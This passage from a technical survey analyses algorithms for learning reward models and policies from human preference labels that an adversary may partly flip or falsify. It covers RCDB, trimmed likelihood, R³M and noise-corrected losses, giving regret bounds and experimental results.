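again up to logarithmic factors. The term in $\sqrt T$ no longer contains $1/\kappa$. The corruption term still does, because an adversary that sees the pair can save its flips for lopsided comparisons. The last term is the cost of early rounds, when the learner still picks poor outputs. With $d=10$, $B=2$, no corruption and all constants set to 1, the RCDB-S bound becomes smaller than the RCDB bound only after about 6 million comparisons.

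It is not known whether the factor $1/\kappa$ in the corruption term is unavoidable for logistic labels. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* studies a related problem in which the learner picks one option and sees a random outcome such as success or failure. In the notation used here, the corruption term of its regret bound is $d(1+1/\kappa)C$, while its lower bound for all algorithms is only of order $dC$. (The paper itself writes $\kappa$ for the inverse slope.)

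The paper also gives an example with two options in which its own algorithm incurs regret of order $C/\kappa$. One option succeeds half the time. The other rarely succeeds, and the adversary erases its few successes. If its success rate is 1.8%, ten erasures are enough to hide every success for about 560 pulls on average, and each pull adds 0.48 to the regret. The algorithm keeps trying this option because the observed failures push its estimate down to where the logistic curve is flat, and it then treats each further failure as almost uninformative. Its confidence bounds therefore still allow for that option being the better one. The paper leaves open whether another algorithm could avoid this loss.

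### Comparing whole episodes when bad outcomes matter most

In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026), an agent produces trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions, and an annotator compares each new one with a fixed reference trajectory. As in the dueling problem, the adversary sees the honest label and can flip at most $C$ labels, in this case over $K$ episodes. The goal is to maximize the average reward over the worst fraction $q$ of trajectories, called the conditional value-at-risk.

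With uncertainty weights and a known environment, the leading terms of the regret bound are

$$\frac d\kappa\sqrt{\frac Kq}+\frac{dC}{\kappa q}.$$

With $q=0.2$, the noise term is $\sqrt5$ times as large as for the ordinary average, and the corruption term is five times as large. The objective can give a trajectory in the worst fifth up to five times its usual weight, and an adversary can target its flips at the features of those trajectories. If the learner must also learn how the environment responds to its actions, the bound has a separate term that doesn't depend on $C$.

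Ni and Lai tested the method on a small simulated problem with nine possible controllers, four outcomes and two reward features. They set $q=0.2$ and flipped 20 labels in 6,000 episodes, or 0.33%. The table shows the range of average regret across four kinds of attack, with ten trials of each.

| Method | Known environment | Unknown environment |
|---|---|---|
| With uncertainty weights | 2,603–2,700 | 3,559–3,630 |
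| Equal weights, wider confidence bounds | 5,367–5,505 | 5,943–6,026 |

Weighting roughly halved the regret when the environment was known. A third method, which ignored corruption, sometimes had lower regret than the robust methods because its confidence bounds were narrower, but those bounds were unreliable. When the environment was known, they contained the true reward for the whole trial in only 80% of trials with 60 flips, and in no trials with 80 flips.

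### A fixed dataset with a fraction of false entries

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an adversary inspects the whole dataset and changes up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its entries. The adversary can flip labels and replace the features of the compared trajectories. The learner knows $\varepsilon$, which here does not denote the size of an input shift.

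The algorithm fits the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that maximize the likelihood of the most probable $1-\varepsilon$ fraction of the labels. Finding the exact solution is hard in general, so the algorithm alternates between keeping the labels that are most likely under the current reward and refitting the reward to them, until the fit barely improves. If the adversary can alter features, the algorithm first filters out suspicious feature vectors.

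Trimming also removes honest minority votes. Suppose 100 people honestly compare two outputs and 73 choose A. The estimated reward difference is $\ln(73/27)$, about 1. If the learner trims 10% of the labels, it drops ten of the votes for B, and the estimate rises to $\ln(73/17)$, about 1.5.

The final step chooses a policy, or rule for acting, and its guarantee depends on how well the dataset covers the relevant behavior. The table shows how the loss in expected reward depends on $\varepsilon$, omitting the factors for dimension, episode length and coverage.

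| Coverage of the dataset | Dependence on $\varepsilon$ | At 1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons vary in every feature direction | $\varepsilon\,e^{\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}}$ | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Good coverage of the target policy, by a measure called the generalized coverage ratio | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Good coverage of the target policy, by relative condition numbers alone | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 | 0.1 |

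More data do not remove this loss, as with any constant error rate, and the theorems already assume a large dataset. In the best-covered case, they require on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, which is about 100,000 for ten features and $\varepsilon=1\%$.

A learner that chooses its own comparisons, such as RCDB, avoids the coverage assumptions because it can explore uncertain comparisons, whereas an offline learner needs the dataset to contain them. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is false, so that $C=\varepsilon T$, RCDB's corruption term per round is $d\varepsilon/\kappa$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon$. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) studies the offline problem for several agents.

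### An error term for every label

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a method called R³M that works with any reward model, including a neural network. Let $\Delta_i$ be the model's reward for the output that label $i$ records as the winner, minus its reward for the loser. R³M adds an error term $\delta_i$ to this difference and minimizes, for each label,

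$$-\ln\sigma(\Delta_i+\delta_i)+\omega|\delta_i|.$$

The penalty $\omega$, between 0 and 1, keeps most error terms at zero. For a given reward model, the best error term is $\delta_i=\max\{\ln(1/\omega-1)-\Delta_i,\,0\}$, so the method adds almost no computation.

Substituting this formula into the loss shows how the error term protects the model. In ordinary training, a label pulls the reward difference toward itself with strength $1-\sigma(\Delta_i)$, which approaches 1 when the label strongly contradicts the model. Under R³M, the strength is

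$$\min\{1-\sigma(\Delta_i),\ \omega\}.$$

With $\omega=0.1$, a label that contradicts a reward difference of 4 has a pull of 0.1 instead of 0.98. The cap also applies to labels from honest annotators who disagree with the majority. If 73% of annotators prefer output A to output B, ordinary training converges to a reward difference of 1 on that pair, while R³M with $\omega=0.1$ would converge to 3.3. R³M still ranks the outputs correctly but exaggerates how much better A is.

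The theorem of Bukharin and colleagues covers a table of separate rewards, one for each combination of prompt and output. If at most $s$ of $n$ labels have a nonzero true error term, and these terms are bounded, the average squared error of the estimated reward differences is at most of order

$$\frac{s+m}{n},$$

where $m$ is the number of rewards in the table. False labels then do little harm as long as $s$ is not much larger than $m$.

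The theorem's penalty corresponds to $\omega=1$. A label's pull is always below 1, so every estimated error term is zero and the method reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood. The theorem therefore shows that standard training already tolerates a small share of false labels. It cannot show that the error terms help or that the method identifies false labels, although the paper presents it as showing the latter. The theorem also has little bearing on language data in which every output appears in only one comparison, because each label then comes with two unknown rewards and $m/n=2$ however large the dataset is.

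### Correcting for random flips

If labels flip at random with a known rate $\rho$ below one half, the learner can correct the training loss instead of looking for false labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed this for preference training in 2024. Write $\ell$ for the usual loss on the recorded label and $\ell'$ for the loss on the opposite label. The corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\ell-\rho\,\ell'}{1-2\rho}.$$

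Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the honest label. In the earlier example with $\rho=0.2$, where 73% appears in the data as 64%, ordinary training would estimate a reward difference of 0.57, while training with the corrected loss recovers the true value of 1.

The correction depends on an accurate $\rho$. If the labels are clean but the learner corrects for 20% flips, it estimates a difference of 2.0. The correction also gives no protection against targeted flips. For the logistic function, $\ell'=\ell+\Delta$, so the corrected loss is $\ell-\frac{\rho}{1-2\rho}\Delta$, and every label's pull increases by $\rho/(1-2\rho)$. With $\rho=0.2$, the pull of a label that strongly contradicts the model rises from almost 1 to about 1.33. The effects of random flips still cancel on average, but the effects of an adversary's flips may not.

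R³M and the noise correction therefore change the loss in opposite directions. R³M limits the influence of surprising labels, which exaggerates reward differences when those labels are genuine. The noise correction recovers the correct differences when labels are flipped at random, but it gives deliberately falsified labels more influence.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots to move, using labels that they computed from the true reward and then corrupted. The most damaging test flipped the labels on the clearest comparisons. The table shows each robot's return as a share of the return from training on the true reward, averaged over ten runs. Each cell lists standard training first and R³M second.

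| Share of labels flipped | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

The shares in the lower rows are calculated from the batch size implied by the paper's reported 6.25%. Performance on HalfCheetah and Ant fell little at 6.25%, but at 25% neither method produced a useful robot. R³M was better in eight of the nine cases, usually by less than the variation between runs. The number of flips, which the paper describes as sublinear, is sublinear only in the size of a training batch. With batches of a fixed size, the share of false labels stays constant as the dataset grows, so the tests don't meet the conditions under which the theorem guarantees convergence to the true reward.

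R³M gained more when the labels were merely noisier. In one test, the return rose from 0.67 to 0.85 for Ant and from 0.41 to 0.65 for Hopper. These labels came from the Bradley–Terry formula with all rewards divided by 2, so they fit the standard model exactly, and removing outliers cannot explain the improvement. A possible reason is that R³M exaggerates reward differences, which partly undoes the division. Another is that R³M has an extra setting to tune, and the experimenters selected settings by the true return, which a developer would not know.

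They also applied the method to the language model Llama-2 7B through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The labels were the original human ones, with no added flips. The next table shows how often another language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, preferred the trained model's answers over its answers before preference training, on 800 test prompts.

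| Method | Dialogue | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO after filtering out doubtful labels | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| SLiC-HF, another preference-training method | 62.3% | 58.4% |
| DPO with R³M | 64.1% | 62.1% |

With 800 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. R³M's lead over SLiC-HF in dialogue could therefore be due to chance, but its lead of about 4 points over plain DPO on both tasks is more convincing. Filtering did as well as R³M on summarization but required training the model twice. When the experimenters flipped additional labels at random, R³M still scored higher than DPO, and its advantage on summarization grew.

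R³M gave a positive error term to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarization labels. Claude 3 agreed with these labels less often than with the rest, so the method finds doubtful ones. But these shares depend on the penalty $\omega$, so they are not error rates. The dialogue labels come from HH-RLHF, where the detector of Pan and colleagues flagged 39%.

### What carries over to neural reward models

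The guarantees for uncertainty weighting and trimming assume that the reward is linear in fixed features. A developer can keep the features fixed by freezing a language model and training only a linear layer on top of it, but the bounds are then very weak. With the $d=4{,}096$ features of the reward model mentioned earlier, $B=1$ and all constants set to 1, the corruption term of RCDB exceeds the largest possible regret after about ten flips in 100,000 comparisons. The guarantee of Mandal and colleagues is little better even in its best-covered case, where it requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most a fifth of a coverage constant. For single-step problems with feature vectors of length at most 1, that constant cannot exceed $4/d$, so fewer than 20 in 100,000 entries can be false.

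If training also changes the features, the matrix $\Sigma_t$ no longer measures how much information the data provide about a comparison, and the proof for the weights fails. Di and colleagues leave robust algorithms for neural rewards to future work. For the two weaker kinds of coverage, the proofs of Mandal and colleagues require the value of the best policy to be convex in the reward parameters, which may not hold for a neural network. Mandal and colleagues also leave open how corrupted data affect language-model training. The algorithm of Ni and Lai relies on exact planning over all policies, which was feasible only because their test problem was tiny.

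For any network, R³M caps each label's pull on the reward difference at $\omega$, and the noise-corrected loss equals the clean-label loss on average when labels flip at random with a known rate. Neither property guarantees that training finds a good reward, or that the reward stays accurate on outputs unlike those in the dataset. The cap also doesn't correct a bias that most annotators share, such as the preference for length in the earlier example. If the model learns this bias, the labels that contradict it are the ones that favor the better short answer, and the cap reduces their pull.
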